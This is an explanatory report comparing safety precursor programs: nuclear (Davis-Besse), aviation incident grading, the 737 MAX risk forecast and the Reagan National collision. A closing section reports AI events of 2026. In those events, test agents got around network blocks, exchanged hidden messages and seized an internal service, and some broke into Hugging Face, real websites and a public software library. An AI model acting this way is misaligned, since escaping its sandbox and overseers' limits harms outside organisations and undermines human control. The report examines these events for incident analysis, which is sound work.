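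The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two of them, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

The NRC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, investigated the delayed inspection. ENR, a construction trade magazine, reported his conclusion that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. According to the NRC staff's reply, the inspector general accepted in his first finding that considering the cost fit the agency's goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on companies, but he contrasted this with the bulletin's aim of protecting the public. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, wrote for all the commissioners that one of the inspector general's five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

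### Penalties and new rules

FirstEnergy agreed to keep the plant shut until it had replaced the head and changed its safety culture. The NRC fined it more than $5 million. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to settle a criminal investigation, and accepted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information while arguing for the later inspection date. The NRC staff who agreed to the delay had therefore relied partly on false information.

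In July 2006 the NRC added safety culture to its routine oversight. When inspectors find a failing, they now consider whether a weakness in culture, such as poor decision-making or a reluctance to raise concerns, contributed to it. If a plant's performance falls far enough, the agency can ask for an assessment of the plant's safety culture. These changes give inspectors a way to connect separate failings that have a common cause. But the changes still depend on inspectors recognizing failings, and for years the inspectors at Davis-Besse thought the clogged filters and dirty coolers were unimportant.

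### From the score to the culture

The score alone shows that Davis-Besse ran for a year at high risk and which barriers might have failed, but not why they were weak. The pump flaw was a design error from the 1970s, so it isn't evidence about the managers of the 1990s. If earlier engineers had given the plant better pumps and a cleaner sump, its score could have been several times lower even with the same managers ignoring the same rust. Plants with equally bad cultures can therefore have very different scores.

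The evidence about culture came from interviews, budgets, work records and videos, and most of it existed long before the score. A precursor program would probably have overlooked it at the time, because a clogged filter adds almost nothing to the calculated probability of core damage. The 28 cooler cleanings were informative because they showed that the staff kept treating a symptom for three years without finding its cause.

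A comparison with similar plants supports the cultural explanation better than the score does. The other plants with reactors from this manufacturer also had cracked nozzles, so the cracks alone are weak evidence about Davis-Besse's management. But none of them seemed to be heading for comparable damage, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The comparison covers only a handful of plants, though, and some may just have had smaller or more recent leaks.

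The signs look clearer in hindsight than they were, because the task force knew about the cavity and worked backwards from it. It did not establish how many other plants had cut staff, postponed modifications and restarted with small leaks without corroding a reactor head. Some of the leakage also had an innocent explanation. From October 1998 to May 1999, a temporary change to the pipework let leakage from the reactor's safety valves escape into the containment, and the total never exceeded the legal limit of 1 gallon a minute.

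That explanation became much weaker after May 1999. The company restored the pipework and the leak rate fell, but the rate stayed several times higher than before and the filters kept clogging with rust. Some of the criticism does not depend on hindsight, because the plant's own procedure required staff to remove boric acid from the head and check for corrosion underneath, and they did not finish this work in 2000.

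Before the corrosion was discovered, the quality auditors had approved of the cleaning in 2000, outside reviewers had noted the leaks without connecting them, and the NRC had considered Davis-Besse a good performer. If a researcher had used those judgements to measure safety culture in 2001, Davis-Besse would probably have looked like one of the safer plants.

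## How aviation collects and grades close calls

The NRC received 165 event reports in 2024, few enough for its analysts to study the serious ones closely. American aviation produces far more. One confidential program alone generally receives over 10,000 reports a month and has collected more than 2.3 million, according to its bulletin, NASA's *CALLBACK*. That is too many to draw an event tree for each, so airlines and regulators grade most close calls with a few standard questions and a table.

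### Where the data come from

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a commercial pilot, describes a minor close call he had while flying himself around California. He briefly clipped the corner of Class B airspace, the zone around a busy airport that pilots need permission to enter, and nothing dramatic happened. The controller had told him to remain clear, but another radio call covered part of the message and he thought he had clearance.

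American law requires operators to notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, including fires in flight. Controllers must also report listed events to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. These mandatory reports, like nuclear event reports, work best for events that someone other than the person involved can observe. A controller could have seen on radar that Accascina had entered the airspace, but could not have seen what he thought he had heard.

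Accascina explained the misunderstanding in a report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA funds this program, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish anyone. Pilots who promptly report an inadvertent violation get limited immunity. The FAA can still act against them but won't suspend their licences. The program excludes accidents and deliberate violations. Its analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, can call the person who filed a report for more detail, but they don't investigate independently.

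The offer of immunity affects what people report. Tamuz found that some pilots filed brief notes about a wrong altitude, apparently just to protect themselves. Others described dangers in detail even though they had broken no rule and had nothing to gain.

ASRS removes the names of people and airlines from its reports. This encourages candour and lets analysts find patterns across the country, but it stops them from tracing a problem to one airline. The analysts also can't order anyone to fix a problem. In one case, they noticed that skilled pilots were nearly losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed distance. Their warning did not reach the right officials at the FAA until several accidents had happened.

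An aviation safety action program (ASAP) operates inside a company, so it can act directly on reports. A committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reads each report. The committee can recommend retraining a pilot or change a confusing procedure. However, a rare hazard may look like an isolated event if each airline sees it only once.

Flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) uses recorder data instead of reports. Equipment on the aircraft stores measurements such as speed, altitude and flap position throughout the flight. Software then looks for exceedances, moments when a measurement crossed a limit the airline chose. One example is descending too fast close to the ground. Under agreements with pilots, a trusted "gatekeeper" can contact the crew and ask what happened without identifying them to managers.

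The FAA began pooling these sources in 2007 in a system called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). It combines airlines' safety reports and recorder data with other data such as radar tracks and weather. Analysts can use it to check whether a problem at one airline also affects others, and airlines can compare themselves with the industry average without seeing a competitor's records.

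Aviation's reporting channels overlap. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts at least eight voluntary FAA programs for different groups of workers. It also cites an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife get reported. Most of those reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. That rate is probably unusually high, because a bird strike often leaves evidence and is rarely the pilot's fault.

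Adding together report totals from different programs can also count the same event twice. NASA accepts electronic transfers of reports that companies have already collected, so an event can appear in both a company's program and ASRS.

### Recorders and volunteers

NASA warns that near collisions may seem more common in one area only because pilots there know more about ASRS. It treats the number of reports as a lower bound on the number of events.

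A change in the number of reports can be hard to interpret, as a program for charter and private operators shows. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) records 1,072 reports from 292 members in the first half of 2025. Monthly reports fell 30 percent, from 210 in January to 146 in June. If reports arrive independently, chance would rarely produce so large a difference between two months. Regulatory violations fell from six to none over the same period. The foundation suggests that seasonal effects, better flying or lower participation may be responsible.

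AIN (2025), an aviation trade publication, considers lower participation more likely because ASRS volume stayed high, at about 11,000 reports a month. This is weak evidence, because ASRS covers so much of American aviation that a change among 292 charter and private operators would hardly affect its total.

Recorder data could help here because they show how many flights took place and how often a known problem occurred. Suppose an airline makes 100,000 flights a year and uses both recorders and voluntary reports to track unstable approaches, in which an aircraft nears the runway at the wrong speed, height or angle. (These numbers are invented.)

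| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable approaches found by recorders | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Unstable approaches reported by pilots | 60 | 120 |
| Share that pilots reported | 2% | 5% |

The number of reports doubled while the approaches themselves became less common. With only the reports, managers might conclude that safety had worsened.

Recorders can also catch risky behaviour that has come to seem normal. On 5 March 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 ran off the end of a runway at Burbank, California, and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had made a steep, fast approach that had worked before, according to *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (Claims Journal, 2015). A pilot who thinks such an approach is routine has little reason to report it, but a recorder program with suitable limits would flag it every time.

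Flight recorders don't show why something happened, which people who file voluntary reports can explain, and they miss some events entirely. In Accascina's case, the aircraft could have flown normally into airspace he had no permission to enter, and an ordinary search for exceedances would have found nothing. Airlines also choose the limits that define an exceedance, so changing a limit changes the count. FOQA doesn't rely on individual pilots to report events, but American law lets each airline decide whether to run the program.

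### Grading what could have happened

One way to grade a close call is by how close it came to being an accident. SKYbrary's *Runway Incursion Severity Risk Calculator* (2022), a page in an online aviation safety library, describes a tool for grading events in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. The tool assigns each event a category from A to E, with A the most critical. Software like this helps people grade similar events consistently.

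*A risk-based framework for assessment of runway incursion events* (Stroeve, van Doorn and colleagues, 2015) objects that such grades depend mainly on the closest distance reached. If a crew crosses a runway without permission while the nearest aircraft is miles away, the event gets a mild grade, although the same mistake five minutes later might have put the crew in front of a landing jet. The paper proposes grading the risk instead of the outcome.

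The Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) working group took a similar approach in its event risk classification, which is intended mainly for airlines. An analyst asks two questions about an event that has already happened:

1. If it had escalated into an accident, what would the most credible outcome have been?
2. How effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that accident?

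The remaining barriers include the one that stopped the event. Barriers that had already failed do not count. The answers lead to a number in this matrix:

| Most credible accident | Effective barriers | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major, with some deaths or serious damage | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
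| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident likely | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Not effective" means that only luck or exceptional skill prevented the accident. The numbers rise much faster than a scale of one to five would, so that a few serious events can outweigh many minor ones. An airline can add them up to look for trends or use them to decide which events to investigate first, but they are not probabilities.

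### One close call, step by step

In a hypothetical close call, a controller clears an airliner with 160 people on board to climb to 10,000 feet. The crew mishears and continues to 11,000, where another airliner is crossing its path. The controller fails to notice. Both aircraft have a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. Both crews follow the instructions, and the aircraft pass safely.

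The most credible accident is a mid-air collision, so the analyst chooses the catastrophic row. The radio procedure and the controller's monitoring had failed, so neither counts as a remaining barrier. TCAS worked, but if it had failed, only the pilots' eyesight or luck could have prevented a collision. The analyst therefore rates the remaining protection as minimal, which gives a score of 500.

Another analyst might give TCAS more credit, because crews train to obey it and both crews did. A rating of "limited" would lower the score to 102, so analysts who agree about the facts can give scores that differ fivefold.

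Accascina's event leaves even more room for disagreement. An analyst would give it a 1 if they thought that briefly clipping the airspace could not credibly have led to an accident. Another might imagine a collision with an airliner but give the event a 50, judging that controllers, TCAS and pilots' eyesight still provided effective protection.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, still considers the method useful. Its *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) calls the method simple and practical, and argues that assessing a past event takes less guesswork than predicting how often something will happen. But it notes that the method assumes a linear chain of causes and that nobody has reviewed it since 2010. The working group no longer meets, so no one is responsible for maintaining the method. It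 needs a list of barriers suited to each kind of operation, and its designers did not intend it for other industries.

### The European scheme

By May 2017, the European Commission had developed a more prescriptive method, the European Risk Classification Scheme, with EU countries and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). ICAO's *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* (2021) describes it as following the core principles of the ARMS method. Analysts using the scheme consider the worst likely accident, not the most credible one as in ARMS, and they assess barriers with a weighted list instead of a general judgement.

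EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* (2020) sets severity by the type of accident and the number of people who could die. A collision in the air with more than 100 possible deaths gets the highest severity score, X. The analyst then finds the barrier that stopped the event and adds its weight to the weights of any barriers that remained after it. For the invented close call, the calculation is:

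| Barrier | Weight | Assessment | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and maintenance | 5 | Comes before the stopping barrier | 0 |
| Planning | 2 | Comes before the stopping barrier | 0 |
| Rules and procedures | 3 | Failed | 0 |
| Awareness and action | 2 | Failed | 0 |
| Warning systems | 3 | Stopped the event | 3 |
| Late recovery | 1 | Assumed to remain | 1 |
| Protections, including luck | 1 | Assumed to remain | 1 |
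| Low-energy event | 1 | Not applicable | 0 |

The total is 5, which the scheme converts to a barrier score of 3. This makes the event an X3, in the yellow band for elevated risk, with a numerical value of 1,000. If thick cloud would have prevented the pilots from seeing each other, the analyst might count late recovery as failed. That one-point change would lower the total to 4 and make the event an X2, in the red band, with a value of 10,000, ten times higher.

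The European scheme gives analysts less freedom in judging severity, but its fixed rules have odd effects. An aircraft that runs off a runway can score no higher than the second severity level, S, even if it carries 300 people. An X2 also has the same value as an actual accident with one death. This is reasonable if the aim is to grade danger instead of harm, but it makes the choice of weights important, and the scheme includes no failure data to support them.

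The weights matter most when analysts add up many events. One X2 counts as much as ten X3s or a thousand X5s, so a single disputed grade can make an airline's risk appear to change. The NRC's precursor index has a similar problem, but its scores at least come from estimated failure probabilities.

### Forecasting accidents across a fleet

Grading one event doesn't show how often a fault will recur. The FAA's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) deals with faults that could affect every aircraft of a particular type. The FAA used it on the Boeing 737 MAX after that model's first crash in 2018. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

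expected accidents = aircraft × flight hours per aircraft × faults per hour × chance that a fault causes an accident

Suppose 500 aircraft will each fly another 60,000 hours, the fault occurs once per million hours, and one fault in 50 leads to a crash. (These numbers are also invented.) The fleet will fly 30 million hours and have about 30 faults, so the forecast is:

500 × 60,000 × 10⁻⁶ × 1/50 = 0.6 accidents

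If each aircraft carries 150 people and a crash kills 80 percent of them, each crash kills 120 people, so 0.6 expected crashes would mean 72 expected deaths. Analysts also calculate the risk to one person per flight hour, here 1.6×10⁻⁸. They need both results because a small fleet may have few expected accidents even if each passenger faces a high risk. A separate forecast for the next 90 days helps the FAA decide how quickly to act.

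TARAM forecasts accidents and deaths, which are easier to interpret than an ARMS score of 500. But it needs much better data, and as with nuclear scores, the human response is often the hardest part to estimate. If the pilots in the example fail to recover one time in 10 instead of one in 50, the forecast rises from 0.6 accidents to 3.

### Whether the graders agree

The limited evidence on whether experts agree when they assess risk is not reassuring. In *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, a study at a large European airline, Karanikas and Kaspers (2016) asked ten accident investigators to assess the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the risk level for 12 real events. The investigators' agreement was low to moderate. A separate test used software to weigh the judgement of 14 experienced pilots and found that only four could serve reliably as experts.

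The investigators' task closely resembles the opening questions of the ARMS and European schemes, so the result casts doubt on both. It is less informative about how much a fixed list of barriers would help. *Do experts agree when assessing risks?* recommends that organisations distinguish experience from expertise and train staff in formal methods of expert judgement.

People may agree more readily about causes than about risk. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) had 125 safety professionals use a system for coding the human causes of accidents. The researchers found the system reliable, both between coders and when the same person coded again, though training affected the results. Coding causes is easier than judging risk in one respect, because coders classify what happened and don't have to imagine what else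 might have happened.

### Whether the grades predict accidents

Even if all ten investigators gave the same grades, the grades could be wrong, because the investigators could share a mistaken belief about how often crews ignore TCAS. Validating the grades would require evidence that accidents are more common after events with high grades, or at airlines with many such events. ICAO's guidance cites no such test for ARMS, and its only references are to ARMS's own documents.

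The nearest evidence is about risk perception in general. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) compared experienced helicopter pilots with candidate pilots and found that the experienced pilots' perceptions of relative risks correlated better with the true frequencies. This gives some support for using experts to rank known hazards, but it doesn't show that they can judge how close an individual event came to disaster.

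A direct test would be difficult because airline crashes are rare. Between February 2009 and January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, no crash of an American airline's passenger jet killed more than one person. Researchers could use less serious accidents instead, but grades that are accurate for runway overruns might not be accurate for midair collisions.

The grades are even harder to validate when airlines act on them. If an airline investigates every event that scores 500 and fixes the causes, its high scores may be followed by fewer accidents than its low ones. The grades would then seem to predict accidents poorly because the airline had acted on them. Researchers would need to know both how the airline graded each event and what it changed afterward.

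## When warnings were recorded and not acted on

After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2018, the FAA forecast that the fault behind it could cause about 15 more crashes. The forecast reached a review board, but the FAA let the aircraft keep flying, and a second one crashed three months later. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near an airport in the Washington area. FAA data from before the collision contained thousands of close encounters between airliners and helicopters at that airport, but the records were scattered across databases and nobody routinely totaled them.

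### The forecast for the 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The sensor was wrong on that flight, and MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency order that specified which existing procedure crews should use but did not mention MCAS.

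By 3 December FAA staff had completed a forecast with TARAM, the agency's method for estimating accidents across a fleet. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, they assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and last about 30 years. They also assumed that, with the emergency order in force, 99 of 100 crews would respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake, and that a crash would kill everyone on board and some people on the ground. They forecast more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths unless Boeing changed MCAS.

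The assumption about crews was the most doubtful. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) adds that the FAA expected crews to react within 10 seconds. In late 2012 a Boeing test pilot took longer than that in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, so the analysts probably didn't know. One slow pilot can't establish the true failure rate, but the forecast is proportional to that rate, so if one crew in 10 failed instead of one in 100, the same method would predict about 150 crashes.

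### What the forecast meant for the next seven months

The committee's staff read the forecast as one fatal crash every two years. That is an average over the life of a fleet that Boeing had mostly not built yet. In December 2018 the FAA expected a fix by July 2019, so the immediate question was how likely another crash was in about seven months. The forecast's own assumptions give a rough answer. If all 4,800 aircraft fly for 30 years and 15 crash, there is one crash for every 9,600 aircraft-years. The fleet had 387 aircraft by March 2019, so:

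387 × 7/12 ≈ 226 aircraft-years

226 / 9,600 ≈ 0.024

The FAA's assumptions implied about a 1 in 40 chance of another crash before the fix. If one crew in 10 failed, the chance would be about 1 in 5. (Good Morning America gives the fleet's life as about 45 years, which would lower the 1 in 40 figure to about 1 in 60.) The lifetime total therefore makes the immediate danger sound greater than the FAA's assumptions implied, but a 1 in 40 chance of losing an airliner to a known fault is still very high.

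The Lion Air crash was evidence that the assumptions were too optimistic. About 240 of the aircraft were in service by then, and the first had started flying 17 months earlier, so the fleet had accumulated at most 340 aircraft-years. At the forecast rate, the chance of a crash in that time was under 4 percent. This evidence is limited because the FAA expected its order to make crews respond better than before. The agency also ran the analysis because an aircraft had crashed, and even a safe aircraft model can crash early by chance.

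A review board in Seattle considered the forecast on 11 December. The FAA had already decided in November to require a redesign of MCAS, so the open question was whether the aircraft should fly in the meantime. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told committee staff that the agency had decided the changes could wait and was relying on pilots, and that he was not familiar with the details of the forecast. The FAA would not say who had seen it, and the committee never established whether any senior leader had. The officials responsible for the fleet may therefore not have seen the forecast. In February 2019, Bahrami and other FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to two congressmen as a "one-off". On 10 March, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed and killed 157 people.

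Pilots and passengers could not weigh the forecast, because it became public only when the House committee released it in December 2019, as FlightGlobal reported. At a hearing that day, Stephen Dickson, who had become FAA Administrator after both crashes, defended the decision not to ground the fleet. According to Aerospace America, he said the agency had believed its emergency order was enough. He also told the committee that no number of accidents is acceptable. That can't serve as a threshold for grounding, because a forecast is never zero and every fleet would have to be grounded. A usable rule would set in advance the highest acceptable chance of another crash while airlines wait for a repair.

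A National Academies panel later reviewed the method and made 13 recommendations for improving it. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that the FAA declined to discuss the 737 MAX analysis with the panel, which is a poor way to learn from such an important forecast.

### Close encounters near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching runway 33 at Reagan National Airport collided with an army Black Hawk helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was flying along the Potomac on Route 4, a helicopter route that passes under the approach. It was at about 300 feet, according to FlightGlobal, although the limit on that part of the route was 200 feet.

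The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, obtained a count of earlier encounters from ASIAS, the FAA's data-pooling system. The count covers 944,179 commercial operations at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports how often an airliner and a helicopter came within certain distances of each other:

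| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Events | Events per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile (about 6,000 feet) | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 390 |
| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 5.4 |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 2.2 |

The 15,214 includes both the 210 and the 85. The NTSB's table gives the 85 as 0.004 percent of all operations, but 85 of 944,179 operations is 0.009 percent.

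These counts come from radar, which can't show whether a pilot had the other aircraft in sight. Controllers at Reagan often relied on visual separation, in which a pilot watches the other aircraft and keeps clear of it. Many of the 15,214 events may therefore have been routine.

Others resulted from the route itself. A helicopter at the permitted 200 feet over the east bank of the river would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal descent to runway 33, so two crews could follow the charts and still produce an event in the most serious row of the table. The altitude limit was also unreliable as a safeguard. Over 13 months, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights through the part of Route 4 where the collision happened exceeded it at some point.

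### Who could see the data

The FAA's air traffic organisation held the radar data, and ASIAS could analyse them, but nobody routinely combined the distances between aircraft to look for patterns. Airlines that belonged to ASIAS could request an analysis, but first they had to suspect a problem. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, reviewed ASIAS data every month, but those data were three to six months old. Neither PSA nor the pilots' and controllers' unions had identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters.

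Military helicopters made 79 percent of the flights on the routes near the airport, yet the Army had no program for monitoring flight data for safety. Defense Department policy required one, but an Army official told the NTSB that nobody had funded it. The Army's near-miss system contained no reports from the area. The NTSB could not have checked ASIAS data in advance, because its agreement only lets it request data about specific airline accidents.

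Some of the data that people did examine were reassuring. Near Reagan, the collision-avoidance system TCAS issued orders to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But TCAS does not issue these orders below 900 feet, so it gave none during the last part of the approach, where the collision happened. It still alerts pilots to nearby traffic at lower altitudes, but about half of the airliners using Reagan did not record those alerts for analysis. ASIAS had identified some risk from helicopters farther from the airport, where TCAS still issued orders.

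Pilots also filed 85 reports about close calls with helicopters through their airlines' safety programs between February 2020 and October 2024. (The match with the 85 in the radar count is a coincidence.) The helicopter reports were about 1 in 190 of the 16,116 reports connected with the airport, so a reader without a particular interest in helicopters could easily have missed the pattern.

As at Davis-Besse, the signs look clearer in hindsight, and an analyst in 2024 would have had many other airports and hazards to consider. But the 75-foot gap could be calculated from the published route and the standard approach, without searching thousands of radar tracks for a pattern. FAA rules already required an annual review of helicopter route charts.

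In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB blames the FAA for putting the helicopter route so close to the approach path, failing to review routes and available data regularly, and failing to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. It also blames the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. More immediate causes included an overloaded control tower and a helicopter crew that did not keep clear of the jet. The NTSB lists the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor. Better databases would therefore have addressed only part of the problem, because some people had already recognised the danger and recommended changes that the FAA did not make.

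### Deciding how many is too many

The NTSB asked the FAA to define a close-proximity encounter objectively and to publish a database of where such encounters happen. The definition matters because the count ranges from 85 to 15,214 depending on which one is used. The FAA already defines a near midair collision as an event in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other or a pilot reports a collision hazard. Its database had only 30 such records near Reagan for the 34 years to March 2021. Radar data showed 348 encounters at 500 feet or less on two helicopter routes between January 2018 and February 2025. The periods differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most such encounters never reached the database.

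Besides a definition, the FAA needed to decide in advance how many serious encounters would trigger a review and who had the authority to close the route. In 2022 it started a process for investigating patterns of this kind, but suspended it after three months to revise it, and had still not introduced it nationwide when the NTSB reported. After the collision the FAA immediately restricted the airspace, and on 14 March 2025 it took that section of Route 4 off the charts, steps it could have taken a year earlier.

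### How an escape affects the next decision

Near misses can also make people more willing to take risks. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but in different versions the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure through luck. Participants rated the manager in the near miss much like the one whose mission succeeded, and better than the one whose mission failed.

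In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through a dust storm. All knew the probability that the storm would wreck the rover. Those who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. The earlier storms should not have changed the decision, because participants already knew the odds. Dillon and Tinsley argue that the same probability felt less dangerous after the rover had survived earlier storms.

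Participants in these experiments risked an imaginary spacecraft, so the size of the effect may not carry over to regulators or pilots. Real decision-makers also rarely know the odds, so a safe outcome gives them some evidence about the risk. The thousands of safe passes near Reagan were evidence that visual separation usually worked, but only weak evidence that it worked well enough. By the rule of three, 39 months without a collision are consistent with a rate as high as one every 13 months. A longer period without a collision would lower that limit, if traffic had been similar in earlier years.

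How a near miss is described also seems to affect how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin tested this with choices about hurricanes and offshore drilling in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012). Participants took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but this effect weakened or reversed when the description made clear that disaster had almost happened. In April 2024 an airline pilot reported passing about 300 feet above a helicopter on the approach to Reagan National Airport (DCA), without any warning from the controller. The pilot asked for better separation from helicopters, but also wrote that the flight "landed in DCA without further issue". A manager who remembered the safe landing would probably have worried less than one who remembered the missing warning.

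## The AI events of 2026 that a precursor program would have to score

On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected unusual activity in the company's research network. Staff traced it to AI agents, models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. The agents were taking a test, and the responders on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the following months, Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British government institute disclosed that agents being tested had also acted against outsiders.

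### The federal definitions

Three US agencies officially named and defined such events in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices that the National Law Review dates to 16 October. The agencies are NIST, which sets technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. They use "super intelligence" (SI) to mean advanced AI, as US federal documents now do, but their definition of an SI agent sets no minimum level of ability.

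A control incident is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's limits on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. The limits can be implicit, and the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

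"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. Hoefer (2026) defends this distinction in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* because tricking an agent is very different from an agent crossing a boundary by itself. The same weak barrier could let both through despite their different causes, so a precursor program would have reason to record both, much as the NRC scores events without regard to fault.

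A near-miss in the federal sense is also an event that came close to a control incident, rather than to a catastrophe. In the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, the stuck relief valve would correspond to a control incident and the missing relay to a control near-miss. A control incident can itself come close to something much worse. The agencies ask companies to grade the severity of both kinds of event but have put off defining the scale.

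### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The test in the OpenAI case was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it on isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, without the safeguards of its public products, so that the results would show the models' full ability.

The warning signs began during training. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that needed files from the internet for a task on 8 May but could not reach them. It tried to get around the block and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and agents that should have been working separately were leaving messages for one another on an internal service. One OpenAI team noticed some of this around then, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant the messages were.

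Agents took administrator control of the internal service on 26 June, and the alert came on 27 June. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and it stopped working. Staff then found the intrusion, cut off the agents' access and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the agents' messages. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

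Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for ways to pass their test ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, and the break-in did not raise their scores.

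Hugging Face itself noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only on 20 July, after an alert the day before about their activity inside OpenAI's own network. That activity had not contributed to the break-in. OpenAI stopped the test, and by 23 July it had shut down the model family mainly responsible. OpenAI found no effect on customer data.

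OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their review left out the warnings of May and June.

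More cases came to light in September. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that on 18 June an OpenAI agent entered an Australian portal for Medicare statistics, which held only aggregate data. OpenAI also found that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, though there was no evidence of a compromise. Transluce, a research lab, described failed attempts to hack a Canadian government site on 28 May and 9 June but could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

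All three dates fall within the 40 days between 26 May, when agents got around the internet block, and 5 July, when OpenAI took the service offline. This may be a coincidence, since some of OpenAI's training runs had permission to use the internet. But NRC analysts routinely search for faults that overlap in time, and an analyst of AI events would want to check this overlap too.

### Tests with an accidental internet connection

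OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a closed simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

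In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It could not reach the fictional target, so it found and broke into the real site, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the third, an unreleased research model stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. Anthropic found this encouraging but wanted more tests.

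A later search of 481 million transcripts raised the number of models that had reached the open internet to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It is less clear how long the connection stayed open unnoticed. A letter from the office of U.S. Rep. Casar dates the research model's case to June. It also asks whether anyone saw unexpected network traffic before 23 July and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the logs. Anthropic did not answer when the letter's signatories first asked about traffic in August.

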